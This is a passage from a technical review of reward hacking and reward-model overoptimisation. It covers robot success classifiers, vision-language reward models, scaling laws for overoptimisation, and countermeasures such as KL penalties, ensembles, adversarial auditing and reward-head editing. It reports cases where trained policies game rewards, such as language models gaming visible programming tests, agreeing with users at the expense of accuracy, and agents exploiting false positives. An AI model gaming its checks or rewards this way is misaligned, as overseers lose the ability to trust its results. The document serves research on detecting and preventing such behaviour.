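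The policy's real successes also go into the negative set, but this is mostly harmless. In the simplest case, all the user's images show the same shelved cup. When 10 per cent of the policy's images also show it, the shelved cup's ideal score is about 0.91. When all of them do, the score falls to 0.5. That is still higher than the score of anything else the robot has tried, so training still favours shelving the cup. But the score can no longer be read as a probability of success, and the cut-off of 0.85 that Johannsmeier and Narang used would reject every shelved cup.

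VICE can learn to reject a trick only if images of it differ from images of a real success. The user's examples must also cover the acceptable ways of finishing, because the classifier treats a success that looks like none of them as a failure. And the robot has to try a trick before the classifier can learn to reject it. That is tolerable when the trick is an odd arm position, but VICE would not protect against an agent that could plan a harmful and irreversible trick in advance and carry it out on the first attempt.

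VICE also needed thousands of success images, according to Singh. An extended method, VICE-RAQ, starts with about 80 and lets the robot show the user 25 to 75 images from its own experience, asking only whether each one shows success. The robot chooses these images using the classifier's probability estimates. With 25 answers and slightly more than an hour of practice, a real robot learned to push a mug onto a coaster. Placing a book in a bookshelf and draping a cloth over a box each took less than four hours and fewer than 75 answers. VICE-RAQ also relies less on the second assumption, because a "yes" can add a kind of success that the first 80 images missed.

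### Learning from success examples without a reward model

*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov) keeps the success examples but drops the separate reward model. In its method, recursive classification of examples, one network $C(s,a)$ learns to predict whether the agent will solve the task in the future if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy learns to choose actions with a high $C(s,a)$.

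Ordinary supervised learning can't train this network, because nobody has labelled the agent's experience by whether it led to success. Eysenbach (2021), in *Recursive Classification*, gets around this by using the network's prediction for the next step as the label for the current one. If the next state is likely to lead to success, the current state probably is too.

Write $R = C/(1-C)$ for the odds that correspond to the network's output. When the classifier is ideal, $R$ equals the discounted probability of future success and satisfies

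$$R(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,P(\text{solved} \mid s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(s',a')\big]$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. This has the same structure as the equations for ordinary returns, with the examples standing in for the reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cup that is on the shelf and will stay there gives $R = 0.1 + 0.9R$, so $R$ is 1. One step before the cup arrives, $R$ is 0.9, and ten steps before, it is about 0.35. The robot therefore gets a signal all the way along, although the user never showed it a half-finished task.

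The network learns to output 1 for the success examples. For a recorded step, its target output is $\gamma w/(1+\gamma w)$, where $w$ is the odds it currently assigns to the next step. If $w$ is 0.5, the target is about 0.31.

The same equation suggests that training would correct the network if it overrated the peculiar arm position. Suppose the arm stays there. No success example shows that position, so the first term is 0 and the equation becomes $R = 0.9R$, which only $R = 0$ satisfies. Each full round of updates would remove a tenth of the remaining error, leaving less than 10 per cent of the original error after 22 rounds. This calculation assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action, as does Eysenbach and colleagues' proof that their method converges. A neural network shares its parameters across all images, so a false success that resembles the examples can keep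 a high value for longer, perhaps indefinitely. Removing the reward model removes one component that can go wrong, but the policy still trains against a learned classifier.

In the best-known demonstration, a simulated robot hand had to pick up a hammer and knock a nail into a board. Earlier work had used a hand-written reward with terms for the distance from hand to hammer, the distance from hammer to nail, and the state of the nail. Recursive classification needed only a few observations of a board with the nail already in it. Eysenbach and colleagues report that VICE and the other methods they compared could not solve the task.

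They also uncovered an assumption that VICE shares but had left unstated. Success examples show where successes happened, not how often the user tried. For a given state,

$$P(\text{solved} \mid s) = \frac{P_U(s \mid \text{solved})}{P_U(s)}\; P_U(\text{solved})$$

where $P_U$ refers to the states the user visited. The examples reveal the numerator but not the denominator. The simplest way out is to assume that the user visited states as often as they occur in the robot's own data.

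Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate the danger with a person who tidies objects onto a shelf at eye level and a robot that mostly works near the floor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of the user's examples show the high shelf and 10 per cent the low one, while the robot's data has the opposite split. The ratio of each shelf's share in the user's examples to its share in the robot's data is 9 for the high shelf and about 0.11 for the low one. The robot would therefore treat the high shelf as 81 times more likely to count as success, even though the person used it only to avoid bending down. Eysenbach and colleagues offer a worst-case version of the objective, which looks for a policy that does well whatever the user's habits were. They also found that the simpler version often works even when its assumption is false.

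### Large reward models and their false positives

VICE and recursive classification both keep adjusting the classifier while the agent learns. Many newer systems instead use a large vision-language model that stays fixed while the policy trains. The model can score many tasks from written instructions, so the user doesn't have to collect examples for each one. But if the agent finds a way to score well without doing the task, the fixed model will keep rewarding it.

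Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied an earlier generation of these rewards in games and simulated navigation. The models converted the instruction and the agent's behaviour into vectors and scored the behaviour by the cosine of the angle between them. Agents trained with this reward often did worse than agents that received a bonus only for reaching novel situations.

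Huang and colleagues trace many of the false positives to two weaknesses of the cosine score. It responds more to shared words than to different outcomes, so "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" get similar scores. It is also insensitive to missing steps and to the order of steps. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may get a good score for only picking up the tool, and an agent that services a machine before switching it off may score as well as one that safely switches it off first. The scores often stayed high when Huang and colleagues reversed recordings, negated instructions or cut out half of the behaviour.

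One paper argues that false positives harm learning more than false negatives do. Intuitively, an agent that misses a reward it deserved can earn it on another attempt, whereas an undeserved reward encourages it to repeat the wrong behaviour. In the paper's experiments with artificial reward models, false positives lowered the final score more. Its mathematical result is weaker than it may sound because it only concerns an upper bound on how far the agent falls short, which false positives raise and false negatives don't. For example, a classifier that rejected every success would teach the agent nothing, even though its false negatives wouldn't raise the bound.

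In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) try to address some of these weaknesses through the training data for their reward model, Robometer. They assembled more than a million recordings, including many failures. The model learns to estimate progress in each frame and the probability of success, and to judge which of two recordings better follows an instruction. Some comparisons pair a success with a failure at the same task. Others include a recording of a different task, which counts as zero progress even if the robot performed that task perfectly. A third kind plays part of a successful recording backwards to teach the model that progress can be lost.

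They then used Robometer to train a real robot arm to move a bowl from a cluttered dish rack to a table. Robometer ended an attempt as a success when its estimated probability of success passed 0.6. For comparison, they ran the same training with RoboReward, which grades attempts from 1 to 5, and ended an attempt when the grade was 5.

| Reward model | Correctly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Final success rate |
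|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% |

The robot started from a success rate of 20 per cent in both cases and practised for about 40 minutes. Only 12 per cent of the attempts that RoboReward accepted were real successes. In the others, the robot had often picked up the wrong object. In a second task, the robot had to put a toy corn cob into a pot and then cover the pot with a lid. RoboReward often accepted corn dropped near the pot, so the robot moved on to the lid too early. The robot's success rate stayed at 20 per cent with RoboReward and rose to 70 per cent with Robometer.

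The results are impressive, but they don't show that Robometer never produces false positives. Even if 15 per cent of its acceptances were wrong, a sample of 18 would contain no mistakes about 1 time in 20. The two reward models also evaluated different attempts, since each was used to train a different policy.

### The wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a task on which Robometer does make such mistakes. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open, and pulling it more than 20 millimetres further without completing the task counted as a *wrong-object failure*. Luo and colleagues trained copies of the same policy with different rewards, including the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task. They then ran the trained policies on a real arm.

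| Reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Re-rendered Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer raised success in simulation by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training on the true completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and barely changed wrong-object failures. RoboReward produced the same pattern as Robometer, as did the training recipe published by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, which uses Robometer to detect success. On one set of drawer attempts, that success test counted 89 per cent of wrong-object failures as successes, but only 73 per cent of real successes.

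An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this. A common measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.85. Against wrong-object failures alone it was 0.54, hardly better than guessing. Only about 17 per cent of the failures were of this kind, and the figures imply an AUROC of about 0.91 against the rest. The many obvious failures hid the few that mattered. (How far accuracy on a fixed test can predict behaviour in general is a separate question.)

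The explanation is similar to the hovering gripper calculation. Under a KL penalty, a kind of attempt becomes more common if it scores better than the attempts it can replace. Most of the starting policy's failures achieved little and scored low, so successes and wrong-object failures could both replace them, even if the wrong-object failures didn't outscore the successes.

Luo and colleagues tested this account by making predictions before training. In a second task, a robot had to stack a red cube rather than a decoy beside it. The starting policy picked a cube according to its position, so each time it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. They used the starting policy's scores to predict trouble in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not increase them in the other two. Because the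 predictions came before training, this is much stronger evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards, although it comes from few tasks.

Their repair needs no new labels. It renders each attempt again with every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its initial place, then scores the altered frames with Robometer. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now appears to have achieved nothing. The last row of the table shows that this removed nearly all of the increase. But the repair requires a way to redraw the scene, which is easy in a simulator, and it targets only credit for moving the wrong object, so it wouldn't catch a gripper that merely appears to hold the right one.

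### Judging the finish and noticing a setback

A robot may also reach the target state and then lose it, for instance by knocking over the shelf where it just placed a cup. A reward model that judges finished attempts well may be poor at detecting this. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. Annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved or undone, so a reference score could fall as well as rise.

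The best evaluators were useful for judging whole attempts. The attempt to which they gave the highest final score was the most complete attempt at the task in at least three quarters of cases, compared with fewer than half for random choice. Even RoboReward was good at filtering, since the tenth of attempts it ranked highest contained about twice the usual share of full successes.

Yet when Liang, Lin and colleagues compared successive moments of the videos, the smaller version of RoboReward detected only 4 per cent of the losses of progress, because its five grades are too coarse to show most changes. Robometer detected 26 per cent, but only 18 per cent of the losses it reported were real. Although VLAC-Cut was the best of the specialised single-camera models at detecting losses overall, it gave at least half of the failed attempts in two difficult groups a score typical of success.

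A popular test misses the gap because it measures how closely a model's scores rise with time in recordings of successful attempts. A model that ignored the video and reported only the elapsed time would get a perfect score, since progress increases with time when everything goes well. In one video, the robot knocks over a bookshelf after 19.6 seconds, which brings its true progress to zero. Only five of the nine evaluators plotted for that video lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two ended with a higher score than before the fall.

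How much this matters depends on what the score is for. To pick the best of ten finished attempts, an engineer needs only a good ranking of those ten. A policy that trains on moment-by-moment scores will meet far more situations, and training favours the ones in which the score is too high. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the accuracy a reward model needs grows with the optimisation pressure on it, and that none of the evaluators they tested is yet accurate enough for this second use. (For language models, researchers have measured how quality changes as that pressure increases.)

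They also tested views in which the camera can't see the decisive part of the scene. None of the interfaces could report that the evidence was insufficient. Most evaluators still reported progress when given two frames at a time from a view that showed nothing of the task. Adding cameras improved the judgements of models that accept each view as a separate input, and three views, one of them obstructed, worked better than a single clear one. The one model that received all the views tiled into a single picture did not improve.

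## How much optimisation can a preference-trained reward model withstand?

Finding the point at which a reward model fails requires optimising past that point while measuring the real quality of the outputs. This is expensive with human judges, because every measurement needs many new judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the judges with a second reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

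### The gold model and its proxies

Gao and colleagues called the stand-in the "gold" model. It had 6 billion parameters, and its scores defined what counted as a good answer. The researchers took pairs of answers that a language model had written to the same prompt, and labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these labels to train "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and used the gold model only to check the results.

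They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which an unchanged policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the KL divergence measures how far the resulting answers, distributed as $\pi$, have moved from those of the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

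For best-of-n sampling this comes to $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constant $a$ describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and $b$ describes how quickly further optimisation reduces that improvement. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

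With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at $d = 2$, or about 150 samples, with a gain of 1. Ten samples give a gain of 0.83. After the peak the gold score declines slowly, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. The gain is 0.95 at 1,000 samples and 0.66 at 60,000. It falls back to zero at about 24 million samples, and the proxy's score keeps rising throughout.

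For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the peak is at about 2.7, and the gain falls back to zero at about 7.4. Values of $d$ aren't comparable between the two methods, since reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. A policy's KL divergence can also become large through changes that don't affect either reward model's score.

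Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, without a theory that predicted them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak for a proxy of a given size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. Surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

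Their curves also suggest that collecting new labels during training helps. If a team splits the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new proxy for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of $b\,d \ln k$. In the example above, using two stages instead of one would double the peak gain, from 1.36 to 2.72, and the peak would come at twice the distance. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same at every stage. Adding stages can't increase the gain indefinitely, because the formula breaks down at very small distances.

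The gold model leaves out the errors human judges can make by preferring an answer that only looks good, as they did with the robot hand that seemed to be grasping an object. The curves describe the gap between the proxy and its labels, and any gap between the labels and what people want is additional.

### Replications and revisions

Some newer methods train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimise too. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted their results well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

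Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then picked from $n$ answers to each of 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. The highest gold score a proxy could reach at any $n$ grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

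This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only about 40 per cent. It remained slow when random noise changed a third of the labels. The exact formula is less certain, because a curve in $\ln M$ fits about as well for the smallest proxy.

Aouad and colleagues also derive the rule from a simplified model, in which gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. No method of using the comparisons can then gain more than

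$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain point, more optimisation is useless without more data, and ten times the data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing answers, so their rule still needs a test with human judges and with a policy that actually trains.

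Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, did train policies, and found that the decline can look quite different from one task to another. When a language model learned to write longer and longer summaries, quality peaked early and then fell, as in the curves from 2022. When it learned to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, the proxy and the true performance rose together for a long time before they separated. In programming, the break came early and abruptly, once the model discovered that it could game the visible tests instead of solving the problem. A team that had fitted a smooth curve to the start of that run would have had no warning. (Beigi and colleagues describe a collapse below the starting model's performance, although in their final results the trained model solves more held-out programming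 problems than before, 37 per cent against 32.)

### Why the gold score falls

Independent random noise can explain why optimising an imperfect proxy gives less than the proxy score promises, but not why more optimisation does actual harm. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 4 points above average on the proxy are then, on average, 2 points above average on the gold model, and answers that score 6 points above are 3 points above. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues conclude from the observed fall in gold score that there must be some other kind of error.

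The analysis by Aouad and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their ideal proxy gives each answer its expected gold score given the comparisons, so an answer about which the comparisons provide no information gets an average score. When such a proxy is optimised, the gold score levels off but never falls. A fall therefore means that the reward model overrates some answers that optimisation can reach. Gao and colleagues suspect that these are answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

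Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that optimising a proxy can also lower the true reward in entirely familiar situations. For example, a household robot might spend a third of its time idle, a third washing up and a third polishing. Its owner values washing at 2, polishing at 1 and idleness at 0, but the proxy swaps the values of washing and polishing. The robot starts with an average true reward of 1. The steepest way to raise the proxy is to turn idle time into polishing, which raises the true reward to 1.33 by the time the idle time runs out. After that, the proxy can rise only if polishing replaces washing. By the end the robot only polishes, and its true reward is back at 1.

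Karwowski and colleagues describe every policy by its *occupancy measure*, the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. The achievable frequencies form a solid with flat sides. Training on the proxy moves the policy's frequencies in a straight line until they reach a side, where they turn and follow it. The true reward rises along the first stretch if the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is under 90 degrees, but it may start to fall after any turn.

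This gives a stopping rule. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle the designers think possible between the proxy and the true reward. They should stop training when the proxy's rate of climb, as a fraction of the steepest rate possible, drops below $\sin\theta$. In the robot example, the rate halves when the idle time runs out. The true angle is 60 degrees (sine 0.87), so the rule stops training exactly at the peak. But if the designers had been sure that the angle was below 30 degrees, they would have continued training and lost the whole gain.

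In tests on small simulated worlds with randomly generated reward functions, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of runs. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type of world. It has to stop as soon as reward might fall under any reward function within the angle, even if the true reward would have kept rising. It also requires occupancy frequencies, which are hard to estimate in a large environment.

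### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

A more common precaution is the KL penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it was no better than stopping training early. Policies that had moved equally far from the starting model had the same gold score with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The penalty also limits useful changes. When Beigi and colleagues added one, the rate at which a model gave in to users who disagreed with it fell from 67.6 to 53.8 per cent, but its helpfulness score fell from 79.2 to 70.1.

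*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a condition under which the penalty may fail completely. The condition depends on how often the reward model makes huge errors. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. For example, a distribution in which that probability is $1/t^2$ is heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is not.

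Suppose the errors follow this second distribution, so that one answer in a trillion has an error above a million. A policy that gives such answers one time in 100,000, and otherwise behaves exactly like the starting policy, raises its average reward by about 20. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.00015, so a KL penalty of ordinary strength would not prevent this. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average reward by 20 through errors alone would require a KL divergence of 200.

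"Catastrophic" may be too strong a word for this policy, since 99,999 in 100,000 of its answers are as good as before, but training has greatly increased its reward without improving its answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, and point out that training won't necessarily find them. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can make the true quality as high as one likes. They think that real errors probably aren't independent of quality.

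To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of answers from an ordinary language model looked close to normal. They also searched for strings of text with extreme scores, and the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. So heavy tails probably don't explain the falls that people have seen so far, although other reward models might have them. A reward with an upper limit, such as a success classifier's probability, can't have this problem. But a policy can still exploit false positives when the limit is 1, as in the hovering gripper example.

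Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose to change what the penalty measures. In robotics the usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies choose, and a single unusual action can have lasting effects. Suppose a robot arm makes one odd movement that puts its gripper in front of the camera, and then holds still for 99 steps, just as the starting policy would have done from there. Its actions differ from the starting policy's at only one step in 100, but it spends nearly the whole episode in a state that the starting policy hardly ever reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures. They also replace the KL divergence with the $\chi^2$ divergence:

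$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1$$

Here $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ are the occupancy measures of the new policy and the starting policy. The $\chi^2$ divergence uses the ratio of the two frequencies rather than its logarithm, so it increases much more than the KL divergence when something very rare becomes slightly less rare. For the policy that exploits one answer in 100,000, the KL divergence is 0.00015 and the $\chi^2$ divergence is about 100.

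The method starts from the correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward in the situations that the starting policy encounters. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy return minus their penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on their work, gives the strength of the penalty as $\sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy. This is $0.8\sigma$ for a correlation of 0.6 and still $0.44\sigma$ for a correlation of 0.9, so the penalty becomes small only when the proxy is very strongly correlated with the true reward.

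Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar regulation and a language model. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy was the average speed of the cars and the true aim was to reduce total commuting time. In every environment, penalising the states visited gave a higher true reward than penalising actions. The $\chi^2$ version was less sensitive to the choice of penalty strength. The method needs another trained network to estimate how much the two policies' states differ, and the designers have to guess $r$ because they can't measure the true reward directly. Any penalty of this kind also ties the agent to its starting policy, so a good strategy that looks nothing like the old behaviour is penalised as heavily as an exploit.

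### Correcting the reward

Other countermeasures try to lower the scores of exploits instead of restricting how far the policy can move. One uses an *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained separately on the same task. Suppose three of them score an ordinary answer at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a strange one at 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0. The strange answer has the higher average, 1.2 to 1.0. A pessimistic rule that takes the lowest score ranks the ordinary answer higher, 0.9 to 0.2. Even when this rule catches exploits, it can also penalise excellent answers that are unusual, because the models may disagree about those too. It also doesn't correct mistakes that all the models share, which are likely if they learned from the same data.

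Beigi and colleagues included an ensemble in their experiments, but it averaged the scores, so it did not test pessimism. Their own method, *adversarial reward auditing*, first trains a language model called the Hacker to get high scores from a fixed reward model by any means. At the same time, a small network called the Auditor is trained to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from genuinely good answers. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations instead of its score, and the Hacker gets a higher reward when the Auditor fails to detect its exploits.

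To avoid training the Auditor to reject good answers, Beigi and colleagues count a Hacker's answer as an exploit only if it passes a test. It must score higher than the answer people preferred, and it must differ from the rejected answer in another way than the preferred one does, as measured in the reward model's activations. They then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward

$$R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

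where $R$ is the original score, $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets the severity. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer that the Auditor rates at 0.9 keeps 81 per cent of its score, and one that it rates at 0.2 keeps 4 per cent. (The scores have to be positive for this to work. Multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it, and a preference model's zero point is arbitrary.)

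The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. "Gaming" is the share of programming answers that exploited the tests.

| Training | Gave in to users | Helpfulness | Gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No countermeasure | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
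| Averaged ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor barely reduced helpfulness and did better than a reward model retrained on the same exploits. But the remaining gaming rate of 18.4 per cent is still nearly five times the rate before reinforcement learning. If $\gamma$ is too high, the method also starts to suppress good answers. An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit was of limited use against a very different kind. One trained on flattery could detect excessive length fairly well, and vice versa, but both were only slightly better than guessing at detecting programming exploits. The frozen Auditor is also a fixed classifier, so a policy can learn to fool it. Beigi and colleagues expect it to hold up because it was trained against a Hacker that tried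 to deceive it, which is reasonable as long as the later policy isn't much more capable than the Hacker.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit the reward model directly and need no further training. In the reward models they study, the last step multiplies a list of internal features $h$ by a list of weights $w$, called the *reward head*, and adds up the results. Liu and colleagues collect pairs in which the reward model wrongly preferred an exploit to a good answer. For each kind of exploit they average the difference in $h$ between the two answers, which gives a direction. They then remove the part of $w$ that lies along these directions:

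$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

where $P$ projects onto the directions and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Suppose there were only two features, confident tone and accuracy, with weights of 2 and 1, and the exploits differed only in tone. With $\alpha = 1$ the weights become 0 and 1, so the model ignores tone. With $\alpha = 1.25$ they become −0.5 and 1, and the model marks answers down for sounding confident. Liu and colleagues chose a strength above 1 for all eight of the reward models they edited, so in each case they were reversing a bias as well as removing it.

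Liu and colleagues tested the method on 967 pairs of good answers and exploits that they had kept out of the editing. Many of the pairs were about law and nearly equal in length. One kind of exploit removes the caveats from a careful legal answer, and one unedited model preferred the version with caveats only 21 per cent of the time. They report that the edit raised the rate of correct preferences by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the kinds of exploit they targeted, though the individual results they list average nearer 24. Fine-tuning the reward model on the examples set aside for finding the directions helped much less.

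As a side effect, three of the eight models became up to 1.9 points worse at recognising exploits that the edit hadn't targeted. On a separate benchmark, one model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 36 to 29 per cent while its accuracy in chat doubled. All of these tests used fixed pairs of answers, and Liu and colleagues did not train any policy against an edited model. A policy in training could still find exploits in the directions that the edit didn't change.

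## Can a reward model that never misjudges a state still reward the wrong behaviour?

Even if the success classifier for the cup and the shelf is perfect, the robot can learn the wrong behaviour because it trains on a sum of scores. Hibbard described another failure that involves no misjudgement when he conceded that his machine would modify people to satisfy them.

### Adding up correct judgements

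Suppose an engineer gives the robot a reward of 1 each time the cup enters the target state, and lets the episode continue afterwards. The discount factor is 0.9. A robot that shelves the cup at its next step and then stops collects 1. A robot that takes the cup down again and puts it back every second step collects

$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.3$$

The classifier is right each time it detects that the cup has arrived on the shelf, but the robot gets the most reward by repeatedly taking the cup off and putting it back.

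The engineer could instead give a reward of 1 for every step the cup spends on the shelf. Leaving the cup there is then worth 10, while cycling is still worth 5.3, so the robot leaves it there. Or the engineer could keep the reward for entering and add a penalty for taking the cup down. A penalty of 0.5 only reduces the value of cycling to 2.9. The penalty has to exceed 0.9 before stopping becomes the better choice, and an engineer who guesses could easily set it too low.

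The best-known case of this kind is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which people try to finish quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after a while, and it circled there, hitting each one just as it came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its score was still 20 per cent higher on average than that of human players. The game counted every hit correctly, but the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

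### A bonus that cancels itself

Designers often add rewards for partial progress, such as points for hitting targets in a race, because an agent that starts out acting more or less at random may never finish and so never get a reward to learn from. This is called *reward shaping*. The lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025) give the example of a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for the queen. A program that captures the queen, both bishops and two pawns and then draws gets 1.1, more than the 1 it would get for winning without a capture.

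Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses of the wrong form. Klassen (2016), in a presentation of the paper with the same title, illustrates the problem with a bicycle that has to pass through four positions to reach a goal worth 100. Each move between positions loses 1, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. The bicycle therefore gains 1 from every round trip and can repeat the trip indefinitely. Something similar happened in a more realistic simulation by Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998. They rewarded an agent for cycling towards the goal but didn't punish it for cycling away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

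The remedy by Ng and colleagues begins with a *potential* $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its usual reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They prove that adding $F$ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. For the bicycle, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route give the same bonus of 3 for moving forward, but they also subtract 3 for moving back. A round trip then earns a total reward of −2, as it did without any bonus.

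The same thing happens to the cup if the potential is 1 when the cup is on the shelf and 0 otherwise. Shelving the cup earns a bonus of $0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$. Taking it down earns $0.9 \times 0 - 1 = -1$, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later. The two cancel, so the robot gains nothing from the loop. It gains nothing from leaving the cup on the shelf either, because the bonus is then −0.1 at every later step, and these losses, once discounted, also add up to −0.9.

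In general, the potential that the agent gains on arriving in a state is subtracted again at the next step, so everything cancels except the starting term:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on anything the agent does, so every policy's return from a given starting state shifts by the same amount. A nearly optimal policy therefore stays nearly optimal.

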